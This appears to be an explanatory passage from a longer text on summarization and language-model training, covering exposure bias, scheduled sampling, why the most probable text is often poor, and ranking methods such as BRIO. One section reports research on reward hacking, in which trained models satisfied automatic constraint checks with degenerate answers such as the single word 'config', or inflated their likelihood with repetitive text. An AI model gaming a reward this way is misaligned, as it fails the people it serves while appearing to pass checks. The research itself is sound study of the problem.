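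Errors add up even without exposure bias. If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens, independently of what came before, a 40-token summary has no errors 67% of the time, and a 400-token summary only 1.8% of the time. The 40-token summary contains 0.4 errors on average. Exposure bias affects the tokens after the first error. In the worst case they are all wrong, and the average rises to 7.2 errors. Doubling the length to 80 tokens doubles the average without exposure bias to 0.8, but raises the worst-case average to about 25.

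Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, take a general bound from research on imitation learning, where a system learns to act from recordings of an expert. Let ε be the average error per token on human-written prefixes and T the number of tokens. The total error R when the model writes alone then satisfies

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

In the example, R lies between 0.4, if mistakes have no consequences, and 16, if each mistake spoils everything after it.

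The upper end may be too pessimistic for models trained by likelihood. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that total error need only grow in proportion to length if training uses the log-likelihood loss, the model can represent the expert exactly, the model uses the same parameters at every step, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Human summarizers don't meet the last condition. For experts who vary, the paper proves that error sometimes has to grow with the square of length, though it need not when mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

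The objective itself is also sound. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that teacher forcing aims to match the distribution of human texts, and that a model that fully succeeded would have no errors to accumulate. How much exposure bias hurts therefore depends on how far real models are from matching that distribution and how well they recover from their errors.

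### How much harm it does

Ranzato and colleagues tested their diagnosis on news headlines with a method called MIXER. It starts with a model trained on references. The model then samples the last two or three words of each headline and is trained on them with a reward, and this training is gradually extended back to the first word. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the ROUGE-2 score rose from 13.01 to 16.22.

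That doesn't isolate exposure bias, because MIXER also trains directly on the measure used to score it. Scores on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, help to separate the two effects. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80, which is hard to explain if the model mainly benefited from learning to handle its own prefixes. But training on BLEU raised ROUGE-2 to 15.1, so part of the gain carries over from one measure to the other.

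He et al. tested exposure bias more directly. They trained a language model on Wikipedia and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by more text from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 tokens, which crowd workers rated from 0 to 5 for quality and consistency with the preceding text.

| Length of the added text | Quality after human text | Quality after model text | Consistency after human text | Consistency after model text |
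| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tokens | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 tokens | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 tokens | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

Replacing the model's text with human text improved quality by about 1% and consistency by about 3%, and neither gap clearly grew with length. Shuffling the words of the real article made the model's continuation worse, but the difference shrank if the model first wrote some text of its own.

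This is good evidence that models can continue coherently after a mistake. It is weaker evidence about summaries, because the workers judged consistency with the preceding text, including any mistakes in it. A sentence about hiking boots after "going to the mountains" would have scored well, but in a summary of the beach post it would be a second error. He and colleagues also concede that a model that ignored all earlier words would easily pass their test.

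Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with texts of up to 512 tokens. They had a small version of GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages and used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, in place of a human writer. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token, then compared the total on the first model's own text with the minimum possible if errors did not accumulate. The total exceeded this minimum by 39% with ordinary sampling, 61% with greedy decoding and 70% with beam search, and the excess grew roughly in proportion to length.

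The two results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. If the excess grows in a straight line to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be about 3% at 40 tokens and 5% at 60. Growth that small could easily go undetected in He and colleagues' ratings, where each quality comparison has an uncertainty of about 2%. This comparison is rough because KL divergence and human ratings are different measures, but it suggests that exposure bias is a minor problem for a one-sentence summary and a larger one for a long report.

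A weakness of the longer test is that a model stands in for the human writer. That model was also trained to maximize the likelihood of Wikipedia text, so it may predict poorly when the preceding text is unusual. Greedy decoding in particular produced very repetitive passages, which people rarely write.

Arora and colleagues also report that log perplexity has a correlation of 0.9997 with error per token on human text. This is almost true by definition, since log perplexity is that error plus a constant. They report a correlation of only 0.40 with error per token on the model's own text, which supports their point that perplexity misses accumulated error. However, both correlations are across different text lengths for one model, so they don't show whether models with lower perplexity accumulate less error.

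The harm is clearest when the input differs from the training data. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English systems on medical texts, then tested them on medical texts and four other kinds of text, including film subtitles and the Koran. Human annotators judged 1% to 2% of the medical translations and 33% to 35% of the others to be at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one system translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it."

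To find out why, the researchers measured the probability of each token in the correct translations and in random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar inputs, the systems gave a higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, so the source text did little to prevent a system from finishing a wrong sentence once it had begun one.

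Wang and Sennrich then trained the systems on samples of the systems' own output, using BLEU as the reward. The share of unrelated translations fell to between 26% and 29% on unfamiliar texts. BLEU barely changed on medical texts, so a test on familiar documents alone would not have shown the benefit. About four fifths of the unrelated translations remained, so exposure bias explains at most part of the problem, unless this training removed only some of the bias.

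### Scheduled sampling

In imitation learning, the standard cure is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. For summaries, this would mean paying people to continue thousands of flawed drafts, one token at a time. Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a much cheaper method, scheduled sampling, in 2015:

1. For each token of a reference, toss a weighted coin to decide whether to keep it in the context or replace it with a token the model generates.
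2. Train the model to predict the next token of the reference, whatever the context now contains.
3. Start by always keeping the reference tokens, and replace more of them as training goes on.

The weakness is in the second step. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the reference, "walk", so training teaches it to write "I took a walk walk". The reference only shows what a person wrote after "long", so the model has no example of what to write after its own choice.

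Huszár (2015) proves in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this flaw remains even with unlimited data. Suppose half of all writers summarize a post as "going swimming" and half as "feeling nervous". When the model generates the first word itself during training, that word is unrelated to the reference that supplies the second, so the target after "going" is equally likely to be "swimming" or "nervous". The best model under this objective ignores the first word, and a quarter of its summaries are "going nervous". If training keeps the reference's first word in half of all cases, the best model still follows "going" with "nervous" 25% of the time. Ordinary likelihood training would reduce that to zero.

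Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image captioning contest. Huszár suspects training stopped before the model reached the bad optimum. In Ranzato and colleagues' experiments, a method of this type raised the BLEU score for translation from 17.74 to 20.12 but lowered ROUGE-2 for headline generation from 13.01 to 12.18.

Huszár also doubts the explanation of bad samples that motivates the method. He attributes them mainly to the direction of the KL divergence that likelihood training minimizes, which favors recall over precision. On this view, a model could produce nonsense even if it handled its own prefixes perfectly.

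### Learning from the model's own summaries

Another approach lets the model finish a summary and then trains against it. Sun and Li (2021), in *Alleviating Exposure Bias via Contrastive Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*, started from Pegasus already fine-tuned on references. For each article they generated a summary ŷ by beam search and added this term to the ordinary loss:

max(0, S(ŷ) − S(y\*) + γ)

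where S is the log-likelihood adjusted for length. The term is zero once the reference scores higher than the model's summary by at least the margin γ. Until then, training raises S for the reference and lowers it for the model's summary.

On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.17 to 44.53. Continuing ordinary likelihood training alone reached 44.39, so the new term accounts for less than half of the small gain. Scheduled sampling reached about 44.3. The method also assumes that the reference is better than the model's summary, which is often untrue in this dataset. When the model's summary is better, the new term trains the model away from it.

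Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, leave the summarizer unchanged and correct its output during decoding. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell human summaries from generated ones at every point in the text. Beam search scores each partial summary by adding the summarizer's own score to a multiple of the discriminator's log-probability that the text is human. They can also retrain the discriminator on the summaries this search produces. The method penalizes text that drifts away from how people write, but a summary can sound human and still be wrong, like the one with the invented picnic.

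On-policy distillation comes closer to asking an expert. The model writes a text, and a stronger model gives next-token probabilities at every position, including those after mistakes. Training then moves the first model's probabilities toward the stronger model's. Unlike scheduled sampling, this gives the model a target that fits what it has written. The stronger model replaces the human expert, so its errors become part of the target.

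### Continuing from part of a reference

*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses references as a starting point for the model's own writing, on mathematics problems that have a correct written solution. The model samples eight answers to a problem. If all eight are wrong, there is no successful attempt to reinforce, so the model makes new attempts that start from the first part of the written solution. Training uses a new attempt if its answer is correct, and the full written solution if every new attempt fails.

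Showing more of the reference makes success more likely but leaves less for the model to write itself. Wang and colleagues take the model's own correct solutions as the ideal training texts and calculate the KL divergence of the accepted solutions from them. Up to a small term, this divergence is smallest when d × S is largest. Here d is the probability that the model completes the solution correctly in a way that differs from the reference, and S is the negative log-probability of the hidden part of the reference.

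Late in one training run, the model succeeded 43.8% of the time when about a quarter of the reference's total negative log-probability remained hidden, and 23.7% of the time when about half did. Starting with about half hidden was still better, even though the model failed more often, because the product was higher as a share of that total (0.099 against 0.080).

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics competitions, with twelve attempts at each problem.

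| Added to training when all eight answers fail | Problems solved at least once | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full reference | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| Correct answers from eight more unaided attempts | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| Solutions continued from part of the reference | 67.3% | 41.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning solved 64.0% of problems at least once, so inserting full references seems to have hurt performance. But the competitions have only 150 problems in total, and the version with eight more unaided attempts also scored below 64.0%, so differences of a few points may be noise. The gap of more than ten points between continuing a reference and copying it is less likely to be noise.

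The method needs a way to check each result. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, but a summary that continues "First date after 3 years" has no single right ending. A classifier or a reward model would have to select the continuations to keep, and its mistakes would enter the training data.

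## Whether more probable summaries are better summaries

Better summaries are not always more probable. A model trained on reference summaries can compute the likelihood of any summary it writes, without needing a reference or a judge. This log-probability helps to detect the mistakes of weak models, but it does little to predict which of two competent summaries people will prefer. Training a model to make its own output as probable as possible can ruin the output.

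### Why the most probable text can be odd

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If someone flips it 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 10^28 sequences have exactly 60 heads, and their combined probability is 8%, while the probability of all heads is less than one in 10^22.

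In information theory, the negative log-probability of a text is the amount of information it carries, and the average of this quantity over a distribution is the distribution's entropy. For the 100 flips, the entropy is 67 nats. About 95% of sampled sequences fall within 4 nats of it, but the mode is far outside this range.

Summaries have the same problem because a good summary can be worded in many ways, and the model divides its probability among them. Suppose a model gives good summaries of the beach post a total probability of 90%, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and gives 1% to the one-word summary "Advice". Each good wording has a probability of 0.09%, so "Advice" is the mode. Sampling from this model would produce a good summary 90% of the time, but choosing the most probable text would always produce "Advice".

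Length adds to the problem. At the average of 0.86 nats per token in the "going to the beach" example, a 40-token summary has a negative log-probability of 34 nats. If the model assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to stopping before the first word, the empty summary has a negative log-probability of 21 nats and is far more probable than the 40-token one.

### Early evidence from translation and stories

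Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found such empty outputs in translation systems. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, they describe a search algorithm that always finds the mode, which is the most probable translation. Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. Beam search had missed the mode for more than half of the sentences. The mode was often empty, so users were better off without it.

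Searching more thoroughly for the most probable translation can make translations worse. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), an English-German system's BLEU score peaked when beam search kept ten partial texts. With wider beams, the translations became shorter than the references. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable translations of one sentence. The most probable is empty and the best is ranked tenth, although most of the ten begin much like the reference.

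For open-ended writing such as stories, Holtzman and colleagues reported in 2019 that decoding for high probability produces dull, repetitive text. A phrase that has appeared twice is easy to predict a third time, so repetition is often probable. In 2020, Hugh Zhang and colleagues found that human ratings rise with a text's probability up to a point and then fall. Meister and colleagues found a similar curve for stories by GPT-2. The models in these studies are weak by current standards, but the coin example applies to any model that spreads its probability over many wordings.

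### Log-probability and human preferences

Stiennon and colleagues tested log-probability as a measure of quality on summaries of Reddit posts. Each comparison used two summaries sampled from the same model at a temperature of 0.7, so differences between models could not affect the result. The table shows how often each measure gave a higher score to the summary that a labeler preferred. The log-probabilities and rewards come from models with 6.7 billion parameters.

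| Measure | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B feedback model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability under the supervised model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| More copying from the post | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Greater length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Another labeler's choice | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

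Random guessing would score 50%, and because labelers disagree with each other, even a perfect measure would score well below 100%. If all pairs from the 6.7B supervised model were equally hard, these figures would mean that log-probability ranked the better summary higher about 57% of the time and the reward model did so about 81% of the time. On news summaries, log-probability matched the labelers' choice on 47.6% of pairs and the reward model on 66.5%.

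Length explains part of this poor result. Log-probability favored the shorter Reddit summary in 70% to 74% of pairs, while labelers slightly favored the longer one. If length were the only connection between log-probability and the labelers' choices, the two would agree on 47% or 48% of pairs for each of the three models. Agreement is higher than that for the supervised models, so log-probability contains some information about quality apart from length. For the feedback model, agreement is 47.3%, which is what length alone would produce.

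This decline probably occurs because weak models write more clumsy or incoherent text, which is both improbable and bad. Better summaries have fewer such errors, so the choice between them depends more on what they cover. A larger scoring model doesn't solve this, since the 1.3B and 6.7B supervised models ranked 90% to 93% of Reddit pairs the same way. Further training can teach a model to rank summaries by probability, but these models had only learned to predict references.

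### Why low temperatures still work

The same project produced a result that seems to favor probable text. Stiennon and colleagues tried different temperatures, as well as nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Temperatures close to zero worked best. For the supervised models, lowering the temperature affected ROUGE more than increasing the model's size.

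The two results are compatible because a low temperature favors the most probable next token, not the most probable summary. This removes many random mistakes, but it does not favor short summaries as total log-probability does. Greedy choice stops only when the end of the summary is the most probable next token. In the earlier example, the empty summary was more probable than the 40-token one, but greedy choice would not produce it because stopping immediately had a probability of only one in a billion.

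Whether more probable text is better probably also depends on the task. A document determines much of what its summary should contain, so the most probable next word is usually a sensible one. A story can continue in many more directions, and always choosing the most predictable one would soon bore the reader.

### Comparing summaries of different documents

Probability could also help a company decide which summaries to show users. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this with a Pegasus model they had fine-tuned on XSum. Crowd workers rated its summaries of 100 documents from each of four datasets from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with perplexity, which does not automatically favor short texts.

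Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs they order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. On XSum, tau was 0.256, so summaries with lower perplexity tended to have better ratings. If there were no ties, the two rankings would agree on 63% of pairs. On SAMSum, a dataset of casual dialogues that the model had not been trained on, tau was only 0.068, which without ties would be agreement on about 53% of pairs.

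Perplexity did not show which documents were unfamiliar to the model. The model had trained only on XSum, yet in random pairs of one CNN/DailyMail summary and one XSum summary, the CNN/DailyMail summary had the lower perplexity 58% of the time. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can be easy to predict whatever the article is about.

Ren, Luo and their coauthors got better results by also measuring how far the model's internal representation of a summary was from those of its training references. Combining this distance with perplexity raised tau over all four datasets from 0.300 to 0.415. Perplexity estimates how sure the model is of its words, but a model can be sure even where its training gives no reason for confidence.

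### The expected information hypothesis

Meister and colleagues propose that good text is about as probable as typical text, rather than as probable as possible. Write I(y) = −log p(y) for the information in a text y, and H for the entropy of the distribution. Their expected information hypothesis is that text people perceive as human-like usually satisfies

H − ε ≤ I(y) ≤ H + ε

for some margin ε. A text with much less information is boring, and one with much more is hard to follow. For the coin, this would favor sequences close to 67 nats and rule out the 51 nats of all heads.

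The researchers tested the idea on stories by GPT-2 and on CNN/DailyMail summaries by BART, both fine-tuned for their task:

1. They generated texts with several decoding rules, including greedy choice, beam search, nucleus sampling and plain sampling.
2. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two criteria. For summaries these were overall quality and how well the text summarized the article.
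3. For every prompt or article, the researchers sampled 100 texts from the model. The average information in these samples served as an estimate of H, and the standard deviation served as ε.
4. They took the reference and the three best-rated generated texts and checked how many fell within the margin. They compared this share with the share of ordinary samples that did.

Highly rated texts fell within the margin significantly more often than ordinary samples, and texts inside it had higher average ratings than texts outside. The worst-rated texts mostly carried too little information. The paper's main results are for stories. Reference summaries also lay close to the model's typical level of information, but this pattern was less clear for the best-rated generated summaries.

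The experiment hardly tests the upper limit, because fewer than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than the margin allows. Most decoding rules avoid such text. So the results support the claim that very predictable text is bad, but they provide little evidence about surprising text.

References are also a weak test of the hypothesis. If a model matched human writers exactly, the references would be samples from its own distribution, and their average information would equal its entropy, H, whether they were good or bad. In the beach post example, the entropy is 1.03 nats. The summary that invents a picnic has 1.20 nats of information, which is closer to the entropy than the faithful summary's 0.69 or its paraphrase's 1.61. Meister and colleagues accept that sounding human is necessary for quality but not sufficient.

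### Reward against probability after training on feedback

Training on human feedback changes which summaries a model writes, and so may change how quality relates to probability. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, examine how the reward of a trained model's outputs relates to their probability under the model it started from. They begin with the best policy under a KL penalty, p₊(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

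log p₀(y) + r(y)/β = log p₊(y) + log Z

If the trained policy is equally likely to write two summaries of a post, the right side is the same for both, so the summary with the lower starting probability must have the higher reward. With β = 0.5, a summary that was ten times less probable at the start must have a reward higher by 0.5 × log 10, or 1.15.

Tan and colleagues extend this to large collections of text. They sample N texts from the trained policy and average both sides of the equation. As N grows, the average of log p₊(y) approaches −H₊, where H₊ is the policy's entropy, so

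average log p₀(y) + (average reward)/β ≈ log Z − H₊

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the two sides differ by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log p₊(y). The right side is constant, so a collection with a higher average log-probability must have a lower average reward.

To test this, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to be helpful. It answered 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 combinations of sampling rule and temperature. Reward tended to rise with log-probability under the starting model for single answers (rank correlation 0.38), but average reward tended to fall as average log-probability rose across collections of answers (correlation −0.93). Higher temperatures produced collections with lower average probability and higher average reward.

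This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within groups reverses when the groups' averages are compared. At any one temperature, a clearly improbable answer may be confused and have a low reward. But raising the temperature makes nearly all answers less probable, and the average reward rises.

The inequality leads to the reversal only because the researchers varied the sampling rule. If they had used a single rule, both averages would settle at fixed values as N grew, and their correlation across collections would match the correlation for single answers. The researchers also created the 50,000 collections by resampling answers from just 25 settings, so the correlation of −0.93 rests on much less evidence than 50,000 independent collections would provide.

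Quality here is also a reward model's score. Nobody asked people whether the high-temperature answers were better, and in the OpenAI experiment low temperatures worked best. The tasks and models differ, but a reward model that overrates unusual text could also produce this pattern.

The comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues offer some independent support for equating probability with quality, because both summaries in each pair are of the same post and come from the same model. The reward model and the supervised model's log-probability ranked the same summary higher in 61.5% of pairs from the 1.3B supervised model and 54.5% from the 6.7B supervised model. Agreement fell to 44.7% for the feedback model, so after training on the reward, the more probable summary no longer tended to have the higher reward. Length is unlikely to explain the fall between the last two models, since the reward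 model's bias toward longer summaries stayed about the same and the log-probability's bias toward shorter ones weakened slightly.

### Rewarding a model for probable output

All of this concerns texts a model has already written, but a model rewarded for probable text during training can also change what it writes to make it more predictable. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a task where the model must answer a request while obeying constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

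A reward based only on the program's checks encourages models to neglect the request. One trained model was asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, and it answered with the single word "config". The answer satisfied the constraint, but another language model rated it 1 out of 10.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what this reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

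log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The program's checks stand in for the first term on the right. The second term is the likelihood of the response given the request alone, and the third is the same for every response. A natural correction is to reward the second term too, calculated with a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers gave each response that met at least one constraint a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the response's average log-probability per token.

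The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated quality from 1 to 10. The last three rows show results with a bounded version of the bonus.

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
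| Checks and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Bounded bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Bounded bonus, no lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Bounded bonus, no upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Training with the likelihood bonus made responses much more probable than the original model's but halved their quality. The responses also became long and repetitive, with only 17.7% of neighboring token pairs distinct, compared with 71.3% before training. Yoon and colleagues call this likelihood inflation, meaning the model makes its output more probable without making it better.

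Averaging over tokens makes this possible. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5, and the model then adds 400 tokens of repetition at −0.1 each. The total log-probability falls from −150 to −190, but the average rises to −0.38, and the bonus triples. Rewarding the total instead would favor very short answers.

The checks alone lowered quality to 2.16, which was most of the loss. Adding the likelihood bonus did not restore quality, and answers went from too short to too long.

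At the averages in the table, the bonus would rise only from about 0.02 to 0.05, while the checks are worth up to 1. But the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the group's average. When all the responses satisfy the same share of constraints, even a small difference in the bonus determines which ones training makes more probable.

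### A bounded bonus

Yoon and colleagues' solution, CALIF, rewards a response for being about as probable as the original model's responses, instead of as probable as possible. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen copy then computes the average log-probability of each, given only the request. Call these ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. Normally ℓ₀ is lower, since constraints push a response away from what the model would naturally write. The reward for a new response depends on its own average, ℓ:

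- Below ℓ₀, the response gets only the reward from the checks.
- Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it also gets a fixed bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing, even if it satisfies every constraint.

Without the lower limit, responses became very short and improbable, as they did with the checks alone. Removing the upper limit made them longer and more probable, and quality fell to 3.51. This drop is better evidence against highly predictable text than the ratings collected by Meister and colleagues, because the two training runs differ only in the upper limit. On average, ℓ₁ is roughly the negative of the original model's entropy per token, so the upper limit penalizes responses that carry less information than usual.

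Across five model configurations, CALIF raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 34.6%, while average quality changed little, from 4.51 to 4.59. Training on the checks alone raised the share to 44.9%, but quality fell to 2.96. CALIF therefore preserved quality but achieved less than half of that gain in constraints. A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a penalty strong enough to restore quality to 3.98 left only 23.0% of constraints satisfied, barely more than before training.

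CALIF assumes that the original model already answers requests well. It can also reject good responses, because its upper limit comes from a single ordinary response, and another ordinary response to the same request would exceed that limit about half the time. In practice, the limits don't seem to need much precision, since a narrower range and a wider one both gave similar results when the researchers estimated the limits from eight responses of each kind.

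Judging quality directly can still improve it more than using likelihood does. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood condition with a language model that scored each response. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, both models tested scored higher on quality than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 and 5.32 against 4.95) but satisfied fewer constraints. The judge used the same instructions as the final evaluation, which probably helped. Likelihood takes less compute, since it requires only one pass through the frozen copy for each response.

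### Likelihood under another model

An experiment in which a different, usually stronger model supplies the likelihood produced better results. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained six models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to write responses that are probable under a larger model from Google's Gemma family. They rewarded responses for low cross-model entropy, their term for the negative log-likelihood under the larger model. The training needs prompts but no references or human judgments.

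Write v for the second model's distribution and p for the policy. The average reward is

Σ p(y) log v(y) = −KL(p to v) − H(p)

where H(p) is the policy's entropy. Maximizing this reward moves the policy toward the second model, but it also lowers the policy's entropy. Without any other penalty, the best policy always writes the second model's most probable text. In the beach post example, if v matched the human writers, a policy that also matched them would have an average reward of −1.03, while one that always wrote A would get −0.69. A KL penalty toward the original policy limits this in the experiment.

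Two language models compared responses to 805 prompts from before and after training. The trained version won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the time, counting ties as half a win. One model, which its developers had fine-tuned on example responses, also won 44.0% of comparisons with a version trained on human-style preferences with DPO.

Some of the improvement did not depend on the scoring model's knowledge. When Gorbett and Shirazi replaced that model with a network of random weights, a small Qwen model still beat its untrained version 55.8% of the time. The figure was 63.0% with the Qwen model as its own scorer and 70.0% with the strongest scorer from another family. Stronger scorers generally helped, though not always.

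These gains are compatible with the results of Yoon and colleagues. The models in this experiment were weak, and a stronger model often assigns low probability to their mistakes. After training, one of the weak models correctly translated "good evening" into French as "bonsoir". Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that log-probability agreed with labelers most often on summaries by their weaker supervised model. As the model being trained approaches the scoring model in ability, there should be fewer errors for this reward to correct.

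The form of the reward may also have helped, because Gorbett and Shirazi compare tokens at the same position in different responses. A repetitive ending therefore can't raise the reward for earlier tokens, as it can when the reward is averaged over the whole response. Repetition could still raise the reward at later positions, where a repeated word may be more predictable than a new idea. The researchers saw no drift toward a few stock responses, but they did not test long training runs or summarization, and they relied on language models as judges.

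### Typicality bias

Even rewards learned from human preferences may favor probable text. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper on the loss of variety in trained language models, reports that annotators tend to prefer typical text (typicality bias). If so, a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward probability along with quality.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that the reward is r(y) + α log p₀(y), where r is true quality and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

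p₊(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The starting probabilities now have an exponent greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution in the same way as a low temperature. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3. The faithful summaries A and B are equally good and start with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. After training, the ratio is 15.6 to 1, so the policy almost stops writing the paraphrase although no judge thinks it is worse.

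The OpenAI comparisons are consistent with such a bias but cannot confirm it. After accounting for length, labelers favored the more probable of two summaries by the supervised models. They may have liked familiar wording, or the less probable summaries may have contained more mistakes. Distinguishing these explanations requires pairs of equally good summaries that differ in probability.

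## Training probability to follow quality

A model trained only on references often gives the worse of two competent summaries the higher probability. Several methods correct this by comparing texts during training and raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The model's probability then becomes a more useful score, but it follows whatever measure decided which text was better, including that measure's mistakes.

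### Ranking candidates against the reference

Liu and colleagues first checked how well a model trained only on likelihood ranks summaries. From BART's candidate summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article, they took the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores. These averaged 53.99 and 33.48 on ROUGE-1, but BART gave the higher-scoring summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time.

Their method, BRIO, continues training a model that has already learned from references:

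1. The model writes 16 candidate summaries of each training article, using a form of beam search that keeps them varied.
2. ROUGE ranks the candidates by their similarity to the reference, from S₁ (best) to S₁₆ (worst).
3. Training lowers the ordinary loss on the reference plus γ times a margin loss:

margin loss = Σ max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i)λ)

The sum runs over all pairs in which Sᵢ ranks above Sⱼ, and f is a candidate's length-adjusted log-probability. A pair adds nothing to the loss once f for the higher-ranked candidate exceeds f for the other by at least λ times the difference in their ranks.

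Suppose the reference for the beach post is "first date at the beach, what should I bring?" and the model writes three candidates of nine words each. Let λ be 0.1, and let f be the average log-probability per token.

| Candidate | Words shared with reference | f before | Push on f | f with zero loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S₁: "first date at the beach, what do I bring?" | 8 | −0.9 | +2 | −0.7 |
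| S₂: "picnic date at the beach, what do I bring?" | 7 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| S₃: "seaside date tomorrow, any tips on what to pack?" | 2 | −0.7 | −2 | −0.9 |

The model starts with the order exactly reversed. Each neighboring pair adds 0.2 to the loss and the outer pair adds 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Training raises S₁ and lowers S₃, while the two gradients on S₂ cancel. The last column gives one set of scores that brings the loss to zero.

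In this example, the method works as designed but teaches the model to prefer S₂, which invents a picnic, over S₃, which is faithful to the post. This happens because S₂ shares more words with the reference.

### Wider search before and after

BRIO raised BART's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.29 to 47.78 and Pegasus's on XSum from 47.46 to 49.07. The beam search results are more telling, because a wider beam finds more probable summaries, which helps only if probable summaries are good. The table gives ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail.

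| Partial texts kept | BART | BRIO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

Searching harder made BART worse and BRIO slightly better. However, probability and ROUGE were still only weakly related. Among 16 candidates from the same model, their rank correlation averaged 0.05 for BART and 0.18 for BRIO.

Liu and colleagues used ROUGE both to rank the training candidates and to score the results, which could exaggerate the gain. When they instead ranked candidates by BERTScore, which compares vector representations of words, ROUGE-1 still rose to 47.53, so the improvement isn't an artifact of how ROUGE counts matching words. But both measures compare a summary with the same reference, and neither can detect a fact that the reference omits.

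Ranking can remove some faults that a model learns from likelihood training. The phrase "click here", which comes from a web link, appears in 331 of the 11,490 test references. It also appears in 96 of BART's summaries but none of BRIO's, probably because it matches nothing in most references and so lowers a candidate's rank. Ranking would reinforce a fault that most references share, because the fault would match them.

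### What the reference term does

The best weight γ for the margin loss was 100. At 1,000, ROUGE-1 fell to 46.83, and with the margin loss alone the model could no longer generate summaries. It could still be used to select among BART's candidates, which gave a ROUGE-1 of 47.28.

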